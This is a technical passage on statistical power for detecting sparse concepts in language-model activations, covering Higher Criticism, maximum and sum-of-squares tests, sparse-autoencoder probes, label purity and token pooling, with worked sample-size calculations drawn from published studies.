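Each coordinate's z-score is the difference between its two sample means divided by the standard error of that difference. If the class means of a coordinate differ by Δ within-class standard deviations, and n examples are split equally between the classes, the z-score has a mean of τ = Δ√n/2 and a variance of about 1. A coordinate that the concept doesn't affect has a z-score with mean 0.

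In the sparse-means problem, k of the d z-scores have mean τ and the rest have mean 0. The goal is to test whether k is zero without knowing which coordinates might have shifted, how many, or by how much. The textbook version assumes that the coordinates are independent, which those of real activations are not. With independent coordinates, a concept that shifts k of them by Δ each has a separation of s = Δ√k.

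The *sum-of-squares test* adds up the squared z-scores, which makes it the direct test of means with every coordinate standardised. Without a signal, the total for 4,096 coordinates averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90, and a 5% test rejects when the total exceeds about 4,246. The shifts raise the average by kτ², so a few large shifts are as easy to detect as many small ones with the same kτ².

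The *maximum test* uses only the largest absolute z-score. Its threshold is 4.37 for 4,096 independent coordinates, because the largest exceeds that value in 5% of samples when none carries a signal. The threshold rises slowly with the number of coordinates d, roughly as √(2 log d), and is still only about 5.45 for a million. The test can therefore search many useless coordinates without needing a much larger signal, but it ignores moderately large z-scores, even when there are too many of them to be due to chance.

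### Higher Criticism and Berk–Jones

*Higher Criticism* counts those moderately large z-scores. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea in his 1976 class notes with a story about a psychologist who runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed a second-level test that measures how many standard deviations the number of significant results is above the number expected by chance, which gives the psychologist a score of −0.43.

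Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, extended this from the 5% level to a whole range of levels. The test first converts each z-score into a p-value, the probability that chance alone would give a z-score at least that large. It then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. If the i-th smallest is p₍ᵢ₎, chance would put about d·p₍ᵢ₎ p-values at or below it, whereas the data have i. The score at that point is

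HCᵢ = (i − d·p₍ᵢ₎) / √(d·p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

The test statistic is the largest score over the smaller half of the p-values. Suppose 24 of 4,096 z-scores are above 3 or below −3. Chance would give 11.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3, so the score at this cut-off is (24 − 11.1) / 3.3 = 3.9.

Because the test takes the largest of many scores, its threshold has to be higher than for a single score. Donoho and Jin's 2015 review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, gives a simulated threshold of 4.73 for a 5% test with 5,000 p-values. The threshold falls to 3.22 if the test skips scores at p-values below 1/5,000, mostly because the smallest p-value is sometimes small enough by chance to produce a very large score. Donoho and Jin often recommend this trimmed version. However, with 4,096 coordinates, it can't reject unless at least five coordinates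 stand out, while the full version can reject because of a single z-score above about 4.4.

The *Berk–Jones* test makes the same comparison between observed and expected counts, but with a likelihood ratio. At each cut-off, it asks how much better the data fit a proportion of i/d than the proportion p₍ᵢ₎ that chance predicts. With q = i/d, and only where q is larger than p, the statistic is the maximum of

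d · [q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

When the expected count is large, the Berk–Jones value is about half the square of the Higher Criticism score. When the expected count is far below 1, it is much smaller, so Berk–Jones gives less weight to a single extreme coordinate. For example, if the smallest of 4,096 p-values is 0.00001, its Higher Criticism score is 4.7, but its Berk–Jones value is 2.2, which corresponds to a score of about 2.1.

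The number of coordinates that carry the concept, k, out of the total, d, affects which test has more power. Sun and Lin (2017), in *Set-Based Tests for Genetic Association Using the Generalized Berk-Jones Statistic*, call a signal sparse if k is below √d and extremely sparse if k is at most the fourth root of d. For d = 4,096, these limits are 64 and 8. They report that the maximum test and a version of Higher Criticism have good power for extremely sparse signals, while earlier simulations generally favoured Berk–Jones for moderately sparse ones. Tests based on sums of squares suit signals that are not sparse. Because k is unknown in practice, they also propose an omnibus test combining several of these methods.

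### A worked case with 4,096 coordinates

Suppose the coordinates are independent, the level is 5% and the target power is 80%. If k = 4 coordinates carry the concept, the maximum test needs a shift of about 3.9 in each of their z-scores. Each then has a 32% chance of exceeding the threshold of 4.37, and the test detects the concept if any one of them does. The sum-of-squares test needs kτ² to be about 230, which means a shift τ of 7.6 in each z-score. With k = 400, the sum-of-squares test needs a shift of only 0.76, while the maximum test needs 1.7.

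The required number of examples is n = 4τ²/Δ². The table gives n for a concept with a separation of 1, which means a shift of Δ = 0.5 in each of four coordinates or Δ = 0.05 in each of 400.

| Test | Shift in z-scores, k = 4 | Examples, Δ = 0.5 | Shift in z-scores, k = 400 | Examples, Δ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 3.9 | 245 | 1.7 | 4,700 |
| Sum of squares | 7.6 | 920 | 0.76 | 920 |
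| Higher Criticism, untrimmed | at most 4.0 | at most 250 | at most 1.3 | at most 2,600 |

The figures for Higher Criticism are upper limits because they include only the power from one cut-off, which is the smallest p-value for k = 4 and z-scores beyond ±2 for k = 400. With four shifted coordinates, Higher Criticism does almost as well as the maximum test. With 400, it does better than the maximum test but may need considerably more examples than the sum of squares. The maximum test and the sum of squares need the same number of examples when k is about 32.

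Sparsity makes a concept easier to detect only when the separation is held fixed. If every affected coordinate instead shifts by the same 0.1, a concept that affects 400 coordinates has ten times the separation of one that affects four, so it is much easier to detect. The sum of squares needs about 230 examples to detect the first, while the maximum test needs about 6,100 to detect the second.

Running both the maximum test and the sum-of-squares test, each at a level of 2.5%, avoids having to guess k and keeps the combined false positive rate to at most 5%. For a separation of 1, the pair needs at most about 265 examples when k = 4 and 1,040 when k = 400, which is 8% and 13% more than the better test alone. The pair is a sensible default for vectors of this size, and its guarantees are easier to work out than those of Higher Criticism.

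### The detection boundary

The case for Higher Criticism is stronger in theory, where d grows without limit. Let the number of shifted coordinates be k = d^(1−β), with β between 1/2 and 1, and let each of their z-scores shift by τ = √(2r log d). The signal gets sparser as β increases and stronger as r increases. When r is below 1, the z-scores of the shifted coordinates are typically smaller than the largest z-score that chance produces among the others.

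Yuri Ingster and, independently, Jiashun Jin found the boundary between what tests can and cannot detect:

- r = β − 1/2 when β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))² when β is between 3/4 and 1

Above the boundary, the false positive and false negative rates of the best test, the likelihood ratio test, both tend to zero. Below it, no test can do better than guessing in the limit. The likelihood ratio test requires the values of r and β. Donoho and Jin proved that Higher Criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary without needing either value, and Berk–Jones does too. The maximum test reaches the boundary only when β is at least 3/4. Fisher's method, a classical test that combines p-values by adding their logarithms, fails throughout the range of β considered here.

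The boundary follows from counting z-scores above a cut-off of √(2q log d). Ignoring slowly varying factors, about d^(1−q) coordinates exceed the cut-off by chance, and this number fluctuates by about d^((1−q)/2). The signal adds about d^(1−β−(√q−√r)²) when the cut-off is above the shift. Detection is possible if the signal's contribution exceeds the fluctuation for some q. For r below 1/4, the best choice is q = 4r, so the most informative z-scores are about twice as large as the shift. A shifted coordinate rarely reaches that level, but an unshifted one is much less likely to. For larger r, the best choice is q = 1, where only the largest z-scores count, so the maximum test is enough.

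Identifying the shifted coordinates requires a stronger signal than detection does. A list of coordinates above a cut-off is mostly correct only if fewer than k unaffected coordinates exceed the cut-off, which requires q > β. Most of the shifted coordinates must also exceed it, which requires r > q. Reliable identification therefore requires r > β. The middle region described earlier, where detection is possible but reliable identification is not, lies between the line r = β and the detection boundary.

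In the worked case, with k = 4 and 245 examples, the maximum test has 80% power, but on average only 1.3 of the four coordinates exceed the threshold. An 80% chance that all four exceed it would require about 570 examples. With k = 400 and the sum-of-squares test, the concept is just as detectable, but there is only about a 6% chance that even one shifted coordinate exceeds 4.37.

The boundary is an unreliable guide to sample size, though. For d = 4,096 and k = 4, β is 5/6 and the boundary corresponds to a shift of about 2.4 in each z-score, well below the 3.9 that the maximum test needs for 80% power. Convergence can also be extremely slow. Donoho and Jin calculated the expected score at the best cut-off for r = 0.05 and β = 1/2, which is above the boundary. With ten billion coordinates, that score is only 2.29, below the 2.50 that the asymptotic formula gives for the largest score under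 pure chance. Language models' layers are all far narrower than that, so a direct power calculation is more useful than the boundary for planning a probe.

The thresholds also depend on knowing how z-scores are distributed when there is no signal. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out that Higher Criticism assumes this distribution is known. The method is also sensitive to errors in the distribution's tails. When Donoho and Jin applied it to the activity of 3,571 genes in 38 leukaemia samples, the p-value was about 0.00005 when calculated from simulated Gaussian noise and about 0.01 when calculated from random shuffles of the data. Both are small enough to reject the null hypothesis, but they differ by a factor of 200.

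### Choosing coordinates for a classifier

Sparsity can also help a classifier, since a probe that uses only the informative coordinates doesn't accumulate noise from the rest. Donoho and Jin use Higher Criticism to decide how many coordinates to keep. They find the cut-off with the largest Higher Criticism score, keep every coordinate above it and give each a weight of +1 or −1. On a lung cancer dataset with 12,533 genes and 32 training samples, this kept 182 genes and classified all 149 test samples correctly. On the leukaemia data, it kept 54 genes and misclassified one of 34 test samples. Donoho and Jin chose these two datasets because they illustrate the method clearly, so they don't represent typical results, but they show that a few dozen examples can be enough in thousands of dimensions when the signal is strong.

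The best classifier may use many coordinates that don't carry the concept. When signals are rare and weak, the cut-off that minimises classification error can be so low that nearly all the selected coordinates are useless. Lowering the cut-off admits more noise, but it also admits more of the true signal, which can reduce the error overall.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) brought this approach to language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A *k-sparse probe* is a linear classifier that uses at most k neurons. There are about 12 trillion ways to choose four neurons out of 4,096, so most methods score each neuron separately and keep the best k. The score can be the difference between the class means, the mutual information with the label, or the size of the neuron's weight in a larger probe. Gurnee and colleagues added two methods. One starts with many neurons and repeatedly retrains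 the probe, dropping the neurons with the smallest weights each time. The other uses an optimisation algorithm that can prove it has found the best subset, but is practical only for small k. In every case, they retrained a logistic regression on the selected neurons.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" applied probes limited to k neurons to more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some properties, such as whether a text is Python code, seemed to have dedicated neurons, mostly in the middle layers. In early layers, the models often represented a property through a combination of several neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated things. Larger models had sparser representations on average, but the effect of scale varied between properties. Some gained a dedicated neuron, some split into narrower properties, and some hardly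 changed. Because of this variation, a power calculation can't use the same k for every property, even within one model.

### Subset scanning

The methods so far compare two labelled classes. *Subset scanning* needs only a reference set of ordinary inputs and a test set that may contain some unusual ones. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (Cintas, Speakman and colleagues, 2021) uses it to find AI-generated images. For each test input and neuron, the method computes a p-value, which is the share of reference inputs whose activation is at least as high. It then searches for a group of inputs and a group of neurons that together have more small p-values than chance would produce, as measured by the Higher Criticism or Berk–Jones statistic.

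With 800 inputs and 4,096 neurons, checking every combination is impossible. The scan starts from a random selection and improves it in alternating steps. For a fixed set of neurons and a fixed cut-off, it ranks the inputs by their share of p-values below the cut-off. The best group is always some number of inputs from the top of this ranking, so there are only 800 groups to check instead of 2⁸⁰⁰. The scan then fixes the inputs and selects neurons in the same way. It repeats both steps until the score stops rising, and uses random restarts to reduce the risk of settling on a poor solution.

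Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*. Their test sets had 800 statements about cities, 10% of them false. They compared the scan with a classifier trained on 1,739 false statements about other topics. They count 4,096 neurons per layer in OPT-6.7B. At layer 20 of that model, one version of the scan found 61% of the false statements, and 45% of the statements it flagged were false. The classifier found 74% of the false statements, and 33% of the statements it flagged were false. At layer 24, the scan was more precise but found fewer of the false statements, and its precision varied widely between test sets. On BERT, between 7% and 11% of the flagged statements were false, about what random flagging would achieve.

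The scan did well for a method that used no labelled falsehoods. However, the guarantees of Higher Criticism don't cover it, because they apply to one fixed collection of independent p-values. The scan searches many groups of inputs and neurons, so it finds a high-scoring group even in pure noise. Using it to test whether a concept is present requires a threshold based on repeated scans of test sets that contain only ordinary inputs.

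### Sparsity depends on the basis

With equal and independent noise, the sum of squares gives the same result whichever set of perpendicular axes describes the activations, but the maximum test's result depends on the axes. For the concept with a separation of 1 in four coordinates, rotating the axes at random leaves the separation unchanged but spreads it over all 4,096 coordinates, with a typical shift of only 1/64 of a standard deviation in each. The sum of squares still needs about 920 examples, while the maximum test needs about 8,500 instead of 245.

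This is why Gurnee and colleagues studied neurons in the model's MLP layers, immediately after the non-linear function. That function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual neurons preferred axes. Most probing studies instead use the residual stream, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. It has no preferred axes, so we have little reason to expect a concept to occupy only a few of its coordinates.

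The concept might still be sparse along other directions. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tested whether activations are combinations of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Activations in all layers of four small BERT models fitted this description considerably better than control data. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns such a dictionary. It converts an activation into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one input, and reconstructs the activation from them. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

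In theory, this could save a lot of data. Suppose an SAE has a million features and one of them carries a concept with a separation of 1. With independent Gaussian features, the maximum test would need about 160 examples to detect it, compared with 920 for the sum of squares on the original 4,096 coordinates. Searching a million features adds little to the number of examples needed because the test's threshold rises slowly with the number of features.

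However, that calculation requires the concept to shift only a few features in total, whereas SAE training makes few features active on each input. A concept can still shift hundreds of features if different passages express it differently. For example, anger in a football report and anger in a letter to a landlord might activate different features, none of which would reliably detect anger alone.

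### Testing sparse-autoencoder probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, including tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, grammatical sentences and the sport an athlete plays. They used the last-token activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. To build an SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the classes, then trained a logistic regression on them with a penalty that pushes weights to zero. The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million features.

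Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods that use the activations directly: logistic regression with a ridge penalty, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Each ordinary method had ten settings to choose from. They tested whether a researcher who already had these five methods would gain from adding SAE probes. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. The test sets had 1,945 examples on average.

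With up to 1,024 training examples and no added difficulty, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The authors had expected little benefit under these conditions, so they also tried four harder ones.

| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data scarcity | 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 | Best method with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any size |
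| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positives from 5% to 95% | Best method with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any share |
| Label noise | 11 shares of flipped training labels from 0% to 50% | Logistic regression against one SAE probe with 128 features | No meaningful average gain at any noise level |
| Covariate shift | 8 datasets with altered test examples, such as translations | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Often generalised worse |

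Under label noise and covariate shift, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the study compared two fixed methods instead of choosing methods by validation score. On Llama-3.1-8B, which was tested under all conditions except covariate shift, SAE probes again brought no overall gain, though they helped on a few datasets.

The covariate-shift experiments show that a sparse probe can fail when its feature tracks specific words more closely than the concept they express. A single SAE feature recognised English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. On French test sentences, its AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

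Kantamneni and colleagues also examined a 2024 result from Bricken and colleagues, who reported that SAE probes using features from all tokens slightly outperformed ordinary probes on a single dataset. When the SAE probes used only the last token, they beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets. The figure fell to 8.7% once the comparison included an ordinary probe that also used all tokens and learned how much weight to give each one, because much of the SAE probes' apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

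Sparsity seemed to help with bad labels on one dataset, but controlled experiments with flipped labels found no such advantage. The dataset was CoLA, a standard set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. A probe with a single SAE feature was about as accurate as logistic regression on the corrected labels, and considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. With only one feature, the probe may have been less able to learn the dataset's mistakes.

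### Why the theoretical advantage may not appear

The most likely reason is that concepts are not sparse enough in SAE features. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the AUC of SAE probes kept rising on almost every dataset as the probes used more features, usually without a sudden jump at a particular number. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most SAE features responded to only one of these concepts, but each concept was spread over several features, and k-sparse probes generally needed about ten features before their performance levelled off. Ten out of many thousands is still very sparse, so this weakens the theoretical advantage without eliminating it.

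An SAE can also lose part of the signal because it reconstructs activations imperfectly. The separation may therefore be smaller in SAE features than in the original activations, which raises the required sample size. If the SAE reduced a separation of 1 to 0.4, the maximum test in the million-feature example would need about 1,000 examples instead of 160, which is more than the sum of squares needs on the original activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with more active features per input gave better probes. This is consistent with SAEs losing signal, although they didn't measure the loss of separation directly.

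The dictionaries themselves may be wrong. *Beyond SAEs* by Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested several SAE designs on synthetic activations built from known features. For one common design, the average cosine similarity between the learned and true dictionaries was 0.98 with 3,072 features but only 0.18 with 12,288. The paper's alternative, which optimises the features separately for each input, recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings and gave more consistent results across training runs on real models. If poor dictionaries are the problem, methods like this one might improve sparse probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

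The ordinary probes were also stronger baselines than the sum-of-squares test in the calculation. That test treats all 4,096 directions alike. Logistic regression with a tuned ridge penalty gives more weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, and regression on principal components uses at most 100 of these directions. If concepts tend to lie in them, ordinary probes already work in far fewer effective dimensions, which leaves less room for an SAE to improve on them.

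Finally, these experiments measured how well probes classify, not how often a test detects a weak signal. Many of the concepts were easy, with ordinary probes reaching an AUC close to 1, which leaves little room for improvement. In the data-scarcity experiments, several methods often had perfect validation scores at the smallest sample sizes, and the procedure broke ties in favour of SAE probes, which weakens those results. The theory predicts the largest benefit for weak signals in a few coordinates, but no experiment here varied the strength of the signal while holding its sparsity fixed.

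For a researcher with labelled examples of a known concept, the evidence still favours ordinary probes. Mueller and colleagues also found that supervised probes recovered the four concepts they studied substantially better than SAE features did, unless the concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. A maximum test on neurons or SAE features is easy to add and would catch a signal concentrated in very few of them, but it would be a mistake to collect less data on the assumption that such a signal exists.

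## When only a few examples or tokens carry the concept

A concept can be sparse across examples as well as across coordinates. Suppose a researcher labels sentences by the gender of the person they describe. "My uncle is a doctor" gives evidence of the label, while "The doctor arrived late" gives none. The *purity* α of a dataset is the fraction of its labelled examples that carry any evidence of the label. Low purity makes a concept hard to detect even when the model represents it clearly. The same problem arises within a passage when only a few tokens express the concept.

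### Mixing marked and neutral sentences

In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Mo Hai and Haifeng Li measured how purity affects probes for gender, race, religion and age. They used six open-weight models: four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and the much larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They built 340 contexts, each combining a sentence frame with a profession, trait or activity. For each attribute, they filled every context with two contrasting words, such as "man" and "woman", to make 680 marked sentences. They also made 680 neutral sentences by filling the same contexts with "person" or "individual".

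A dataset with a purity of 0.3 contains 30% marked sentences, labelled by group, and 70% neutral sentences with random labels. The probe was a logistic regression on middle-layer activations, averaged over each sentence's tokens. Hai and Li scored it by cross-validation and kept all sentences from the same context in one fold.

When every sentence was marked, the AUC was 1.00 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. At a purity of 0.3 with 300 sentences, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

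Models with an AUC of 1.00 can also have very different separations, because any separation above 4 gives an AUC of at least 0.997. The cross-fitted separations ranged from 8 for gender in Qwen to 40 for age in the largest GPT-2. Part of that separation came from the rigid templates. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase the sentences, the separations fell by 43% to 76% in the three models they retested, though the AUC stayed at 0.98 or higher.

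### The purity law

Hai and Li derive the best AUC that any probe can reach at a given purity. They assume Gaussian scores with the same spread for all sentences and place the neutral sentences halfway between the two marked groups. In units of that spread, marked positives score s/2 on average, marked negatives −s/2 and neutral sentences 0. The AUC is then an average over three kinds of positive–negative pair:

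| Pair | Share of pairs | Average gap | Chance of the right order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both marked | α² | s | Φ(s/√2) |
| One marked | 2α(1 − α) | s/2 | Φ(s/(2√2)) |
| Neither marked | (1 − α)² | 0 | 1/2 |

Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives the *purity law*:

AUC(α) = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

At a purity of 0.3, both sentences are marked in 9% of pairs, one is marked in 42%, and neither is marked in 49%. However large the separation, the probe does no better than chance when neither sentence is marked, so the AUC cannot exceed 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. With a separation of 1, the limit is 0.58.

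Under these assumptions, a non-linear probe can't rank the sentences better than a linear one, because the higher a sentence's linear score, the more likely its label is positive. On the real activations, across 72 settings with 300 sentences each, the linear probe detected the attribute in 69, a small neural network in 53 and a support vector machine with a non-linear kernel in 46.

To test the law, Hai and Li estimated the separation s once for each model and attribute from fully marked sentences, then predicted the AUC at nine purities. The median prediction error was 0.015 and the largest was 0.048, for gender in BERT. These results support the arithmetic of mixing marked and neutral sentences, but they are a weak test of the estimated separations, because the law gives nearly the same curve for any s above about 6.6 and every estimate was above 8. Hai and Li had also mixed the data exactly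 as the law assumes.

At a purity of 0.3 the errors were larger, and every AUC was below the limit of 0.755, by 0.03 to 0.08. Each probe had about 240 training sentences, only about 72 of them marked, so it learned an imperfect direction. Combinations with larger separations came closer to the limit, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between separation and AUC. The law predicts almost no difference between the combinations, so those with larger separations probably came closer because their direction was easier to learn.

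Natural text may also violate the assumption that unmarked sentences are neutral. Hai and Li took 160 of their neutral sentences about professions and labelled them by whether men or women dominate the profession. Gender probes trained only on marked sentences separated the two groups with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87. This did not affect the main results, because the neutral sentences there were labelled at random. If the labels in a corpus follow such stereotypes, counting only the sentences with explicit markers would understate the purity.

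### The threshold for the AUC test

The purity law also gives the lowest purity at which the AUC test has a chosen power. The expected AUC must exceed 0.5 by (z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ)σ₀, where δ now stands for the level and 1 − γ for the power. As before, σ₀ is about 1/√(3n) for n balanced held-out examples, and the z-values add up to 2.49 for a 5% level and 80% power. When α and s are both small, the purity law simplifies to AUC − 0.5 ≈ αs/(2√π). Setting this equal to the required excess and solving for α gives

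α*(n) ≈ 2.05(z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ) / (s√n)

The next table compares this approximation with the full purity law for 300 held-out examples, a 5% level and 80% power.

| Separation s | Required purity, approximation | Required purity, full law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The approximation works up to a separation of about 2 and then becomes far too optimistic. Once a marked example scores above practically all neutral ones, a larger separation adds nothing. The AUC then exceeds 0.5 by about α, so the threshold becomes (z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ)/√(3n). With 300 examples, this gives 0.083 for 80% power and 0.055 for 50% power. Hai and Li use the 50% threshold when they discuss language models, all of which have separations this large.

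Below the large-s limit, halving the purity quadruples the number of examples the AUC test needs. With s = 1, the test needs about 30 held-out examples if all are marked and about 2,700 if one in ten is. The larger sample contains 270 marked examples, nine times as many as the test needs without the neutral ones. Researchers who can tell which examples are marked should usually drop the others.

The threshold holds only if the probe already has the best direction. On synthetic data with a known separation, Hai and Li's trained probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the predicted purity to reach 50% power. At a fixed purity, that means about four to six times as many examples.

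### Detection below the threshold

Hai and Li conclude that below the threshold, no test at the chosen level can reach the chosen power, but this doesn't follow from their derivation. The purity law limits the AUC of every classifier, and a test need not use the AUC.

Suppose a researcher knows the right direction and the separation is 20. Marked examples then score around 10 or −10, and neutral ones around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If 5 of 300 held-out examples are marked, the researcher can find them without looking at the labels by picking the five scores furthest from zero. The researcher then predicts a positive label for the high scores and a negative label for the low ones. If scores and labels were unrelated, all five predictions would be right with probability 1/2⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. The test therefore detects the signal at the 5% level with a purity of 0.017. At that purity,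 the AUC test would succeed only about one time in eight, and it needs a purity of 0.055 for 50% power.

The AUC test discards evidence here because it uses only the order of the scores. A marked example counts no more if it scores 10 than if it scores 4, and the random order of the 295 neutral examples adds noise. *Randomization inference on cell effects under absorbing treatment onset* (2026) describes the same weakness in tests of treatment effects. Even a large effect changes a rank-sum statistic only through the fraction of pairs whose order it reverses.

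This tail test depends on several assumptions:

- **The direction comes from other data.** Five marked examples among 300 are far too few to learn a direction in thousands of dimensions. In Hai and Li's setting, a researcher could learn it from a separate set of fully marked sentences.
- **The separation is very large.** Among 295 neutral Gaussian scores, the most extreme one is further than 3.75 from zero in 5% of samples. Marked examples reliably clear that distance when s is about 12 or more. The estimated separation was that large for 22 of the 24 combinations with template sentences, but for only 3 of the 12 with paraphrases.
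- **Neutral scores have light tails.** Heavy tails wouldn't raise the false positive rate, because the labels would still be random under the null hypothesis. But neutral outliers could push marked examples out of the top five and lower the power.
- **The labels of the marked examples are right.** With one error in five, the p-value rises to 6/32, or 19%. A test that tolerates one error needs eight marked examples.
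- **The researcher fixes the number of extreme examples in advance.** Trying five, then six, then seven until one works would raise the false positive rate.

The calculation also assumes that the number of marked examples is fixed. If each example is marked at random with probability 0.017, a sample of 300 contains at least five only 56% of the time. Raising the power to 80% requires a purity of about 0.022, which is still a quarter of what the AUC test needs.

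The tail test's advantage over AUC grows with sample size, because it needs only five marked examples regardless of the number of neutral ones. With 3,000 examples, the purity it requires falls to 0.0017, while the purity AUC requires for 50% power falls only to 0.017. The separation has to rise slightly so that the marked examples still stand out from the larger number of neutral scores. Higher Criticism also uses extreme values to detect a signal that lies in a few coordinates.

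The number of marked examples still limits every test. With only four, even a researcher who knew which ones they were could not get a p-value below 1/16, which is above 5%.

Hai and Li's conclusion is nearly right for weak signals. At low purity, the best possible test with a known direction gives more weight to extreme scores. In a calculation that assumes Gaussian scores, the AUC test needs about 10% more examples than the best test when s = 1, 45% more when s = 2, and three times as many when s = 3.

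Statisticians have studied tests between these extremes for decades. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) describes a rank statistic that Stephenson and Ghosh introduced in 1985. For probe scores, the statistic counts how often the highest score in a subset of m examples belongs to a positive, across all such subsets. With m = 2, this is almost the same as the AUC test, and larger values of m put more weight on the top scores. According to *Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies* (2022), Conover and Salsburg showed in 1988 that such ranks can give the most powerful test when a treatment has a large effect on a small fraction of people. The researcher has to choose m in advance, as *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) notes. For a probe, it makes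 sense to test both ends of the ranking, since marked negatives have unusually low scores.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

A passage of 100 tokens has 100 activations at each layer, and a probe must reduce them to one score. *Mean pooling* averages the activations. A linear probe's score for the average activation is the average of its scores for the individual tokens, so tokens unrelated to the concept dilute the signal.

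Suppose the concept raises the scores of m of a passage's T tokens by Δ standard deviations, and the noise is independent between tokens. The average score then rises by mΔ/T, and its noise has a standard deviation of 1/√T, so passages with and without the concept are separated by mΔ/√T standard deviations. If one token in 100 shifts by 4 standard deviations, the separation is only 0.4.

*Maximum pooling* uses only the highest token score. It keeps the full shift of that one token, but the highest score in a passage without the concept rises with length. The highest of 100 pure-noise scores averages about 2.5, and the highest of 10,000 averages about 3.9. The table shows the resulting AUCs under the same assumptions.

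| Length of passage | Signal | AUC, mean | AUC, maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 tokens | 1 token shifted by 4 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 tokens | 1 token shifted by 4 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 100 tokens | 50 tokens shifted by 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Choosing between mean and maximum pooling over tokens resembles choosing between the sum-of-squares test and the maximum test over coordinates. By the sample-size formula for the AUC test, detecting the single shifted token in 100 takes about 170 held-out passages with mean pooling and about a dozen with maximum pooling. When the signal is spread over 50 tokens, mean pooling needs about 30 passages and maximum pooling about 300. In real text, neighbouring tokens share much of their noise, so averaging removes less of it than these figures assume.

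Dilution matters most in long documents. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies probes that monitor Google's Gemini models for harmful content, which may fill only a small part of a long input. An *attention probe*, which averages over tokens using learned weights, triggered too often on long inputs. The paper's alternative applies several learned scoring rules and uses only the highest-scoring token under each rule instead of a weighted average.

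Another option in the same paper averages scores within a sliding window of fixed length and takes the highest average. This suits concepts that span a phrase. If each token's score in a ten-token phrase shifts by only 1.3 standard deviations, the average over the window covering the phrase shifts by about 4.1 standard deviations of that average, so the phrase stands out about as clearly as the single token in the table.

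A researcher can also raise the share of tokens that carry the concept before averaging. Agarwal compares 19 pooling rules, including averages over only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, over only named entities, and over all tokens weighted by the attention they receive. Such rules help only if the concept appears in the selected tokens.

### The SuperActivator study

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, studied how evidence for a concept is distributed over tokens. They used three image and three text datasets with labels marking the part of each image or passage that expresses the concept. The texts were student essays with marked counterclaims and rebuttals, customer reviews of an Apple operating system, and Reddit comments expressing emotions. The Reddit comments originally had no marked spans, so GPT-4o added neutral text around them. The study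 used Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct on both images and text, CLIP on images, and Qwen3-Embedding-4B on text.

The researchers learned a direction for each concept and scored every token along it. Training a linear classifier on individual tokens worked best for finding these directions. Most tokens that expressed a concept did not score unusually high. In one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of them scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept. But most images with the concept contained at least one token above that threshold. The study calls the highest-scoring tokens *SuperActivators*.

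Goldberg and colleagues flagged a passage as containing a concept when the highest score among the passage's tokens passed a threshold. For each concept and method, they chose the layer and threshold that worked best on validation data. They evaluated the methods by F1, which combines the share of flagged passages that contain the concept with the share of passages containing the concept that were flagged. The table gives the results for linear classifiers on Llama's text activations.

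| Method | Essays | Reviews | Reddit comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last token's score | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
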